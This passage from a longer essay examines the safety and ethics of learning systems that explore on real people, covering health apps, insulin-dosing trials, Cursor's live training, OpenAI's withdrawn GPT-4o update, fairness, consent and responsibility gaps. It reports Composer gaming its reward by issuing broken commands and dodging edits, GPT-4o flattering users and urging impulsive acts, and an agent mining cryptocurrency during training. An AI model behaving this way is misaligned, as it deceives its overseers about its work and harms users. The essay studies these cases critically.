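Most of the health algorithms make small decisions, such as when a phone should suggest a walk. One needless message is only a nuisance, but according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a walking app called HeartSteps "cannot explore arbitrarily" because people who get too many messages find them a burden, tune them out or stop using the app. Those who stop no longer benefit from the app or provide data for the algorithm to learn from.

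### Limits set before the trial

Designers start with a short list of actions that clinicians consider acceptable for anyone in the trial. For a messaging app, the only two actions may be sending a message and not sending one. Designers also rule out some actions in certain situations. For example, HeartSteps sends nothing when the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving.

They then set a minimum and a maximum probability for each action. With limits of 20% and 80%, the algorithm can choose an action more often as evidence for it grows, but can never choose it every time or rule it out. These limits apply to every decision, whereas the conservative bandits described earlier only keep total reward close to a baseline.

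Where a wrong choice could injure someone, a clinician reviews the algorithm's choices and can reject them. Staff or software also monitor the trial for faults, and the trial stops if harm reaches a preset level. For example, researchers who expect 2% of patients to have a serious reaction might stop as soon as six of the first 100 have had one. They would then have less than a 2% chance of stopping needlessly if the true rate is 2%, and a 94% chance of stopping if it is 10%. But six people have to be harmed first, and a slow-acting harm might not appear until all 100 have had the treatment. The count is also harder to interpret when the algorithm keeps learning, because reactions to last month's policy are weaker evidence about this month's.

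### HeartSteps

The HeartSteps app encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk more. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe how they designed its learning algorithm. They had first run a 42-day study with 37 healthy but sedentary adults, in which the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion at each of five times a day. They used the results to set the algorithm's starting estimates, and also found that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study.

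The learning version treats each user separately.

1. At five times a day, chosen by the user, the app records the situation, including where the user is, how regular their recent walking has been and how many messages they have had lately.
2. The algorithm calculates the probability that a suggestion would do more good than harm.
3. It adjusts that probability to fit within the limits, then sends the suggestion with the adjusted probability.
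4. It counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes, takes the logarithm as the reward, and updates its estimates overnight.

This is Thompson sampling with two changes, which show up in the formula for the third step:

P(send) = min(0.8, max(0.2, P(benefit now > η))).

The limits are 0.2 and 0.8. The term η is the estimated reduction in later rewards from sending a message. A suggestion can get someone walking in the next half hour and still make them less responsive next week, so an algorithm that optimized only for the next half hour would send too many. To estimate η, the app keeps a "dosage" score. At each decision time, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a message since the previous decision time. Each message's contribution to the score halves in a little under three days.

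Liao and colleagues gave the lower limit as 10%, but *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the trial afterwards, gave it as 20%. Both papers gave the upper limit as 80%.

In the trial, 91 people wore an activity tracker for a week, then received suggestions with a fixed 25% probability for another week before the learning algorithm took over. It is hard to tell whether the algorithm learned anything, because the randomness in Thompson sampling can produce convincing but meaningless patterns in its estimates. To check, Ghosh and colleagues reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials in which suggestions had no effect.

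In the real trial, the algorithm came to favour one choice almost all the time for 18 of the 63 users with enough data. About 20% of the simulated trials produced a count at least that extreme, so the count could be due to chance. But for 17 of those 18 users the algorithm favoured sending the suggestion, and no simulated trial had that many such users. The algorithm also seems to have learned to adjust to a user's location and to how regular their walking was. It showed no sign of learning from how much people used the app, which the designers had expected to matter.

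This is fair evidence that the algorithm learned something about some users. It doesn't show that they walked more than they would have with random suggestions, because everyone in the trial got the learning algorithm.

### What a minimum probability costs

If the suggestions are useless to a HeartSteps user, and ten days of data are enough to establish this with certainty, an algorithm with a 20% floor still sends her a suggestion one time in five. At five decision times a day, she gets one useless message a day, or 80 over the remaining 80 days of a 90-day trial. A 10% floor would cut that to 40, and a 1% floor to four. The ceiling likewise withholds one suggestion a day from a user who would benefit from all of them.

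Because these losses never shrink, average regret per decision settles at 0.2 points if each useless message carries a 1-point penalty. The algorithm is designed to accept this, so it fails the usual test of a good exploration rule, which is that average regret falls to zero.

Liao and colleagues accept this drawback for two reasons. First, researchers want to use the data afterwards to evaluate other policies. As the previous section explained, they do this by giving more weight to actions the algorithm seldom took. To evaluate a policy that always sends a message, they would have 80 messages with a weight of 5 each under the 20% floor, but under a 1% floor they would have only four with a weight of 100 each, from which they could learn almost nothing.

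The other reason is that people change. The user might move to a flat beside a park and start to welcome the suggestions, and an app that had stopped sending them would never detect the change.

Whether a probability floor is acceptable depends on the worst action it covers. One useless message a day does little harm, but nobody could defend an algorithm that had learned that a drug dose was dangerous and still gave it to one patient in five. Designers have to remove dangerous actions before they set the floor, as HeartSteps does for drivers. If they miss one, the algorithm will keep taking it because of the floor.

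### Oralytics

Oralytics sends phone prompts to people at risk of dental disease and uses a sensor-equipped toothbrush to measure how well they brush. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team tried an early version on ten people in spring 2023. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days, and the algorithm made two decisions a day for each of them. The university's ethics board approved the plan, and the team registered it publicly, as its US government funding required. The team could not then make ad hoc fixes to the algorithm mid-trial without making the trial hard to replicate.

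The algorithm is again a form of Thompson sampling, but it passes its estimates through a smooth curve, which makes the results easier to replicate. It learns one set of estimates from everyone and updates them on Sunday mornings. The team pooled the data because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about one person from noisy data. In simulations built from the trial's results, pooling raised the average brushing score from 69.4 to 69.7, a gain too small to matter for dental health. Because about five people joined every two weeks and their data were pooled, exploration with the first participants mainly helped those who joined later.

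Trella and colleagues planned a response to each kind of fault. Every morning the system drew up a schedule of decisions for the next 70 days, and each patient's phone saved it when they opened the app. The server failed on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time, and their phones kept using the saved schedule. On three days, including one of those four, the system could not read its database for one, one and five people, and it replaced their schedules with coin flips. When data failed to arrive, the system learned without them. A separate fault spoiled the records of seven patients, which left 72 for analysis.

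Choosing at random is a sensible fallback when the worst outcome is an unnecessary prompt, but a system that doses insulin would have to fall back on a doctor's decision.

The trial's data suggest that the algorithm learned when prompts help. They helped in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning for people who were already brushing almost ideally and had received more prompts. Simulations showed that chance could easily have produced a third pattern, which looked just as convincing.

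It is less clear that learning algorithms of this kind improve health. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* compared three groups, who received messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only a question about their mood. Depression scores fell by 25% on average across all three, and the learning algorithm did no better overall. It seemed to help people with mild depression, but the researchers found this only in an unplanned analysis. People who got only the mood question answered it more often than the other two groups did, which is some evidence that the extra messages took up some of people's attention.

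*Personalized Glucose Management With AI* reports a better result from a short study of a bandit algorithm that recommended ways to eat less carbohydrate and walk after meals. Participants' blood sugar responses improved by 23% on average. The algorithm updated its policy only once, so participants experienced very little ongoing exploration.

### Insulin dosing

Too much insulin can lower a person's blood sugar enough to kill them, so it would be unsafe to let an algorithm try random doses on patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the algorithm learn by trial and error on a simulated patient instead.

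Researchers trained a model of how blood sugar responds to insulin on the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They then used it to simulate patients while training a second model to choose doses. The second model received a reward between −1 and 1 for each predicted blood sugar level, with the lowest reward for any level under 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the threshold for low blood sugar. Training also penalised doses that differed from what the doctors had prescribed, which kept the model's choices close to normal practice.

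The simulated patient was only roughly accurate. On records from outside the main data set, its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.28 mmol/L, which is large for a target range of 3.9 to 10. Wang and colleagues therefore increased the system's contact with patients in stages. On the past records of 40 patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. Doctors then reviewed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients.

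The last stage was a trial with 16 hospital patients, each treated for up to five days. Physicians reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and could reject any of them, but adopted 90.2%. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. The share of time patients spent below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

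The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to credit the algorithm with the improvement. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients to recruit, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin themselves would lower blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L, exactly the drop they then observed with the algorithm. The trial's size also limits the safety result, since seeing no severe episodes among 16 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

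*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that did have a comparison group. It randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, the AI group's blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the specialists' group. The plausible range for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points in the specialists' favour to 8.0 in the system's. This met the trial's standard of ruling out that the system was more than 6 points worse. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

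Several of the researchers worked on both systems, but Ying and colleagues describe theirs only as machine learning, so the trial is better evidence for AI dosing under medical review than for reinforcement learning. Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, which could mean that nearly all of them were good or that the physicians had largely stopped questioning them.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials of various AI insulin systems, published between 2020 and 2025. None reported an increase in severe low blood sugar, but the trials were small and short, and one had only six participants. Doctors, patients or built-in controls also kept the systems within narrow bounds, so the results do not show that an algorithm could safely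 learn by trying uncertain doses on patients. Wang and colleagues designed their system, RL-DITR, to avoid learning this way.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor, the coding company, trains two of its products on customers' reactions. The products vary their output at random, and training makes them more likely to produce the outputs that customers respond to well.

The older product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

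0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model earns more by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to customers to collect the data for the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers were otherwise working as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and they would have rejected nearly all the suggestions that disappeared.

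Tab has an enormous amount of data by medical standards. HeartSteps could have made at most about 41,000 decisions in the 90 days that Ghosh and colleagues analysed, and Tab handles that many requests in nine seconds. The model can therefore learn without exposing any single programmer to much exploration. But a fault that affects one request in a million would occur 400 times a day.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that writes code and runs commands for the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the same reason as in the previous section, that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Their loop has five steps.

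1. Serve the current version to customers and record how they respond.
2. Turn the responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Run the new version through a set of coding tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. Release it if it passes.

The whole loop takes about five hours, so customers may use several versions in a day.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users. With the new version of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the extra satisfaction. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are small, but with this many users even a small difference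 can be reliable.

#### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer also learned two unwanted habits. One was issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken one. A broken command therefore let the model avoid the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with broken commands as failures.

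The second habit was asking a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Composer learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question involves no edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never began to favour editing again, so without intervention the model would have edited less and less. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

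Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, deliberately, because silence is often the best choice for a product that interrupts people as they type. For Composer, which people ask to do a job, the same zero was a loophole. In the terms of the first section, both habits were failures of the reward, because exploration produced them but the reward reinforced them.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more loopholes to exploit. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with, because customers trying to finish their work will complain, whereas a simulator only records a higher score. The argument is reasonable for broken commands, but it doesn't hold when customers like the behaviour that harms them.

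### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists more serious effects, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

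Some expert testers had reported before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over the expert testers' reports and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. OpenAI said in the statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted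 in Willison, 2025).

This full release was not randomised exploration. Everyone was due to get the same new model, so there was no comparison group, and the purpose was to improve the product rather than to learn what the update did. The earlier A/B test was an experiment, but it failed as a safeguard because the update looked good on the ratings, preferences and usage it compared. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

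The size of the test matters for rare harms. If the update led one user in 100,000 to do something they badly regretted, a test with 500,000 users would include about five such people, and a release to 500 million about 5,000. The company would find the five only if it had decided beforehand to look for them. The episode is strong evidence that approval ratings can miss bad behaviour, but weak evidence about how much damage this update did, because OpenAI did not publish any count of people harmed.

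The designers of HeartSteps faced a similar problem, since a message that works now can do harm later. They subtracted an estimate of the later harm from the immediate benefit. A chatbot company would need to know how its users were doing weeks later to make the same correction, and a thumbs-up doesn't show that. OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned the decision to release. It promised to test for flattery, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

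### Review, detection and repair

| System | Who reviewed the plan or release | How soon designers could notice harm | What they could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | University ethics board | Daily data on brushing and app use | The prompts, but perhaps not a patient's loss of interest |
| RL-DITR insulin trial | Hospital ethics committee, then a physician for each dose | Seven blood tests a day | Low blood sugar, if staff caught it in time |
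| Cursor's Composer | The company, using its own tests | Usually within an hour | Most edits to code |
| GPT-4o update | The company, using its own tests and testers | About three days | The model, but not what users had done on its advice |

The main difference between the reviewers is that an ethics board has no product to ship, while Cursor and OpenAI judged their own releases. The patients in the insulin trials also gave written consent, and a company that wanted to sell such a system might have to satisfy medical device rules. A technology company can choose to adopt these procedures. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial by a team mostly from Google.

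A review is also easier when the algorithm can do only a few things. Oralytics has only two possible actions, so a board can consider both. Nobody can read everything that Composer or ChatGPT might write, so the companies test samples of behaviour instead, and a large set of such tests did not detect GPT-4o's flattery.

Frequent measurement helps designers notice harm only if they measure the right thing and someone is watching the results. In the RL-DITR trial, patients wore continuous blood sugar sensors, but the researchers left the alarms off and did not use the readings to guide treatment. A dangerous drop between two of the seven daily blood tests could have gone unnoticed for hours unless the patient felt ill. Software feedback may slow down because Cursor expects its agents to work alone for longer. A customer who checks in every few hours will discover a mistake later, after the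 agent has built more work on top of it.

Restoring an old version of the software is easier than repairing the harm done by the new one. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but not a command that deleted the only copy of a file. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but someone who had quit a job with the model's encouragement would still have been out of work.

Slow recruitment limits how many people a mistake in a clinical trial can reach. The Oralytics trial enrolled about five people every two weeks, so a serious fault in its first month would have affected roughly ten. A company that releases a new model every five hours can replace a bad one the same day, but by then many of its customers may have used it.

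## Who bears the risk and who is morally responsible

When a learning agent tries an action that looks worse than one it already knows, the person in front of it bears the risk, and much of the benefit goes to people the agent will meet later. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would rather have whatever looks best today.

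Data sharing affects how much of the benefit goes to the people who took the risk. Suppose a home robot that lifts people out of armchairs needs 1,000 trial lifts to establish that a new hold is safer than the old one. If it learns from only one user, at two lifts a day, the trials take 500 days, and that user then has the better hold for as long as he keeps the robot. If 1,000 homes pool their data, the company can run all the trials in ten of them within 50 days, and the other 990 get the safer hold without any trials. Pooling exposes far fewer people to the risk than separate trials in every home would, but it gives the ten households a stronger reason to ask why they were chosen.

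### Sharing the burden between groups

Raghavan and colleagues asked whether one group of users can be worse off because another group is present. In their example, a navigation service sends each driver over one of two bridges, and it is not known which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either.

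If the service serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge. An optimistic rule then sends the drivers who have a choice over the less familiar bottom bridge. Compared with a service that had never served the majority, this slows those drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can come close, in both cases, to the better of the outcomes with and without the majority.

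The harm in the example is small. The proof sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T points for T drivers. With a million drivers, that is a thousandth of a point per trip, and only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 points in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because it depends on fixing the number of drivers in advance, and the harm disappears as that number grows without limit. They consider a more persistent problem, in which an algorithm can make one group do all the exploring.

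Suppose groups A and B each have an established drug, worth 0.5 points per patient to A and 0.7 to B. Both could also take a new drug that is worth nothing, though nobody knows that yet. By Baek and Farias's formulas, over roughly 22,000 patients, A would need about 80 trials to rule out the new drug if each group worked on its own. B would need only about 41, because a larger difference takes less evidence to detect. If the groups share their data, 80 trials are enough for both, but that leaves open who takes part in them.

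| Arrangement | Trials in A | Trials in B | Points A loses | Points B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 80 | 41 | 40 | 29 | 69 |
| Lowest total loss | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Bargaining solution | 60 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 44 |

An algorithm that minimises total regret runs every trial in group A, because each trial loses 0.5 points there and 0.7 in group B. A then loses as much as if it had never shared its data, while B learns from A's trials without losing any points. Baek and Farias proved that, in their basic model, any algorithm with the lowest possible total regret gives no benefit from sharing to the group whose best option is worse than every other group's. A standard upper-confidence-bound rule does this without being programmed to treat the groups differently.

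Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It compares each group's loss with what the group would have lost by learning alone, and chooses the division that maximises

(loss A avoids by sharing) × (loss B avoids by sharing).

If either group avoids nothing, the product is zero. The bargaining solution in the table scores about 146. An equal split scores about 11, since it leaves B hardly better off than if it had learned alone. Nash showed in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats groups in identical positions identically, it gives the same answer whatever units measure each group's gains, and removing an option it did not choose doesn't change the result.

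In this example, the bargaining solution raises the total loss by about 10%. When Baek and Farias simulated the same problem over 3,000 decisions, the increase was 4.7%.

They also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, using the records of about 5,700 people grouped by race. Compared with learning from each group alone, the policy with the lowest total regret cut one group's regret from 74.8 to 5.6, but another's only from 78.6 to 71.1. The bargaining solution lowered the worse-off group's regret to 54.0 and increased total regret by just 1%, but it raised the other group's from 5.6 to 25.4. Some patients in the better-off group would have received wrong doses so that patients in the other group could receive fewer wrong doses, which a doctor would find hard to explain to them.

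The calculation also counts every wrong dose equally, whether or not it causes a haemorrhage. Like a limit on average harm, it can spread small losses fairly between groups and still allow one person to suffer a very large one.

In some cases nobody has to bear the burden of exploration. Raghavan and colleagues proved that if users vary enough, an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best does almost as well as any agent that explores on purpose, because the variety among users supplies the evidence. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, so that experience with one action provides information about the others. This assumption is more plausible for choosing news articles than for lifting people.

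### Consent and outside review

Even when a risk is divided fairly, the people who bear it may not have agreed to it. Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016) that systems which run experiments on their own pose risks that had received too little attention in the earlier controversies over Facebook's experiments. They considered the matter urgent because such systems were arriving in transport and healthcare, which people depend on, and they warned that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to autonomous experiments.

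Informed consent is difficult to apply to exploration. In an ordinary drug trial, a doctor can name the two drugs and the odds of getting each. An exploring agent changes the odds as it learns, and a robot arm or a language model can do things that nobody listed beforehand. If the company asks the man in the armchair to accept "service improvements", he does not know what he is accepting. He could meaningfully consent to at most one new lifting speed a day, within a stated range, with a physiotherapist present for the first ten. Designers therefore have to limit the exploration before asking anyone to consent to it, as the health researchers in the previous section did.

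Linnet Taylor argues for outside checks on software companies in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Bioethicists wrote the Nuremberg Code (1947) after the Nazi medical experiments and the Belmont Report (1979) after the Tuskegee syphilis study, setting rules for experiments on people. Taylor argues that software companies now experiment on whole populations with no comparable check. Her examples include biometric payment systems tried out in refugee camps, where people are poorly placed to refuse. She also objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, when they are the subjects of the experiment.

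Research ethics committees are not well prepared to review learning agents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on eight interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It found that ethics committees usually judge a project once, before it starts, although many harms from AI research appear later. Corporate committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret. The institute recommended several rounds of review for high-risk projects. This suits learning agents particularly well, because a committee that approves one is approving a range of possible behaviour, and the agent may soon behave in ways within that range that nobody discussed.

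Many AI researchers don't report any ethical review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to identify papers from two large AI conferences that had collected new data from people. Of these papers, 25.8% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. The share reporting consent was 43.8% at NeurIPS and 2.6% at AAAI. These figures measure reporting rather than conduct, since some teams may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Psychology researchers, by contrast, routinely report both review and consent.

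A company can also avoid the question by describing its experiment as product development, though this doesn't change the risk to the man's hip. The US definition that McKee starts from covers systematic investigations meant to produce general knowledge, so a robot maker that wants a better lift for its own customers can say it has no such aim.

### An untested default is also an experiment

Defenders of experiments reply that people face untested decisions all the time. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom research, points out that a teacher who tries something new is already running an uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk that pupils get the inferior treatment. The same applies to robots. If a company sells every customer a robot that uses the first hold its engineers thought of, it exposes all of them to an unknown risk and will learn little from the result.

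People can object more to an experiment than to either of the policies it compares. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some participants read that a decision-maker had imposed policy A on everyone, some read the same about policy B, and others read that the decision-maker had randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which worked better. When the policies concerned the design of self-driving cars, 11.5% objected to A, 19.0% to B and 28.0% to the experiment.

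In the four experiments where the researchers analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a random test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made the same complaint, though nobody had asked those people either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, proposed a simpler explanation. An experiment contains both policies, so it attracts objections from everyone who dislikes either one. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a host who hands out the two desserts at random. The self-driving-car figures fit this account, since the 11.5% and 19.0% who objected to the individual policies add up to 30.5%, slightly more than the 28.0% who objected to the experiment. When Dietvorst and colleagues compared experiments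 with the policy each person was likely to dislike more, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they reanalysed. They left out the other two of the nine scenarios because they thought the designs were flawed.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* that people do object to experiments on policies they approve of. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, three other researchers found this aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not after they changed the wording and offered more possible answers.

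People's choices may matter more than their stated opinions. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of getting low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked a randomised test as the most moral option, but in a second group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test. However, the participants could earn money by later predicting how well each policy worked, so they had a reason to want the information. The worst that could happen to a household was also only an unhelpful letter or a reminder inside the fridge.

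These studies suggest that most people will accept a test of two harmless options, but they contain almost no evidence about tests that could injure someone. The reply that an untested default is also an experiment has the same limit. It works when the default is as uncertain as the alternative and both are acceptable, but an exploring agent doesn't guarantee those conditions. If a physiotherapist has already watched the slow lift succeed thousands of times, trying a fast one exposes the man to a new risk. The reply also doesn't show that consent is unnecessary, and it may be a reason to ask people about the default too.

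### People who never agreed

A user can refuse the robot, at least in principle, but a visitor, a toddler or a pedestrian usually can't. Taylor makes the related point in Issues in Science and Technology that regulators can no longer assume an experiment affects only one visible group of people.

The bargaining scheme doesn't cover bystanders either. It is meant to leave each group with a smaller loss than it would have had by learning alone. The neighbour downstairs had nothing to learn and would have lost nothing without the robot, so any risk leaves him worse off. He doesn't receive the robot's service, so later improvements to it can't make up for his loss.

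Some researchers experiment on people without asking them. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* looks for lessons for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through wild populations and that individual residents can't opt out of. It describes political scientists who have run experiments on voters without their consent since the 1920s, when one of them sent some Chicago districts information about registering to vote. This precedent offers limited support for exposing pedestrians to a car that is still learning, because they can't avoid the car as easily as a voter can throw away a leaflet.

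When individual consent is impossible, a company can consult the neighbourhood, put up notices and give passers-by a way to stop the machine. Notices help only people who can read them and have another route. A stricter limit on risk is a more important protection. It seems reasonable that someone who neither agreed nor benefits should face no more danger from a learning robot than from the ordinary equipment it replaces, even if the user has accepted more. A designer could enforce this limit with the separate safety budget for bystanders suggested earlier.

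### Matthias's argument

Suppose a robot tries a new hold on a man and he falls. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, and control requires being able to foresee what the machine will do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. An operator who uses it as the manual describes answers for the results. If the brakes fail in a way the manual does not mention, the operator no longer had control, and we look to the manufacturer.
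3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result of learning.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. He saw reinforcement learning as a particularly clear case because the agent learns in its working environment and cannot avoid mistakes while learning.

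Premise 3 is the weak point because it is often false of risks, even though it is true of single actions. Nobody can predict which action an epsilon-greedy robot will take at a given moment, but an engineer could have worked out, before selling the robot in the first section, that it would very probably injure someone within a year. Similarly, we blame a factory owner who removes the guard from a saw, even though the owner doesn't know who will lose a finger.

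This reply is especially strong for exploration, because people have to choose its limits. Someone set the 20% floor in HeartSteps, and someone must decide a robot's safety budget, the actions it may try, the room it practises in and whether the shield stays on. They can foresee the effects of these choices, at least roughly. If a designer says that nobody could have predicted what a robot did, it is fair to ask why they let it try actions with unknown results.

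The reply doesn't cover every case. Alibaba's engineers may well not have foreseen that a coding agent would start mining cryptocurrency during training, although any company that trains such an agent now has been warned. Each person's responsibility can also shrink when many people share it. One engineer sets the exploration rate, a manager picks the homes, a committee approves the plan, and the family teaches the robot a bad habit by correcting it carelessly.

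A learning agent's exploratory action can cause someone to fall even when everyone has taken proper care. Nobody may then deserve blame, as when a patient dies in a well-run drug trial, but the company running the agent still owes the person who fell an explanation and help.

### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias's problem is several problems with different causes, some technical and others organisational or legal. They distinguish four gaps, illustrated here with the example of the fall.

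| Gap | What is missing | After the man's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No one was careless or meant harm |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to those affected | The engineers can't tell him why the robot chose that hold |
| Public accountability | An institution that answers to citizens | The city that supplied the robot can't explain its decision to do so |
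| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Everyone assumed that someone else had checked the new holds |

Distinguishing several gaps is more useful than describing a single one, because closing one can leave the others open. A lawsuit against the manufacturer, for example, might establish who is to blame without explaining what happened. A lack of active responsibility matters before anyone is hurt, while the harm can still be prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that such gaps can also arise with machines that don't learn. They reject the views that the problem is insoluble, that it is imaginary, and that one new law or technical tool would solve it. They propose designing the whole system of machines, people and institutions so that it responds to human reasons and so that at least one person involved understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

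Other philosophers remain divided over responsibility gaps. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts them into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who think they exist but needn't worry us, and those who are worried. The last group includes optimists, who expect to fill the gaps, and pessimists, who don't.

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges pessimists about these gaps to say more exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. Some critics go further and hold that too many people are responsible for harms caused by AI, since the designer, the seller, the user and the regulator can each answer for a part. On this view, the difficulty is to stop them from blaming one another.

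Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about medical AI whose reasoning doctors can't inspect, accept that responsibility gaps are real. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. A good hospital might do this, but a company facing a large claim has a strong incentive not to, so the proposal works best if a hospital or city requires the company to accept this responsibility before the robot arrives.

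For exploration, a gap in culpability seems the least plausible of the four responsibility gaps, because somebody authorised the trials.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Although the car was not exploring by reinforcement learning, the case is relevant because a company was improving an unfinished system on a public road, a paid supervisor was supposed to catch its mistakes, and Herzberg had never agreed to take part.

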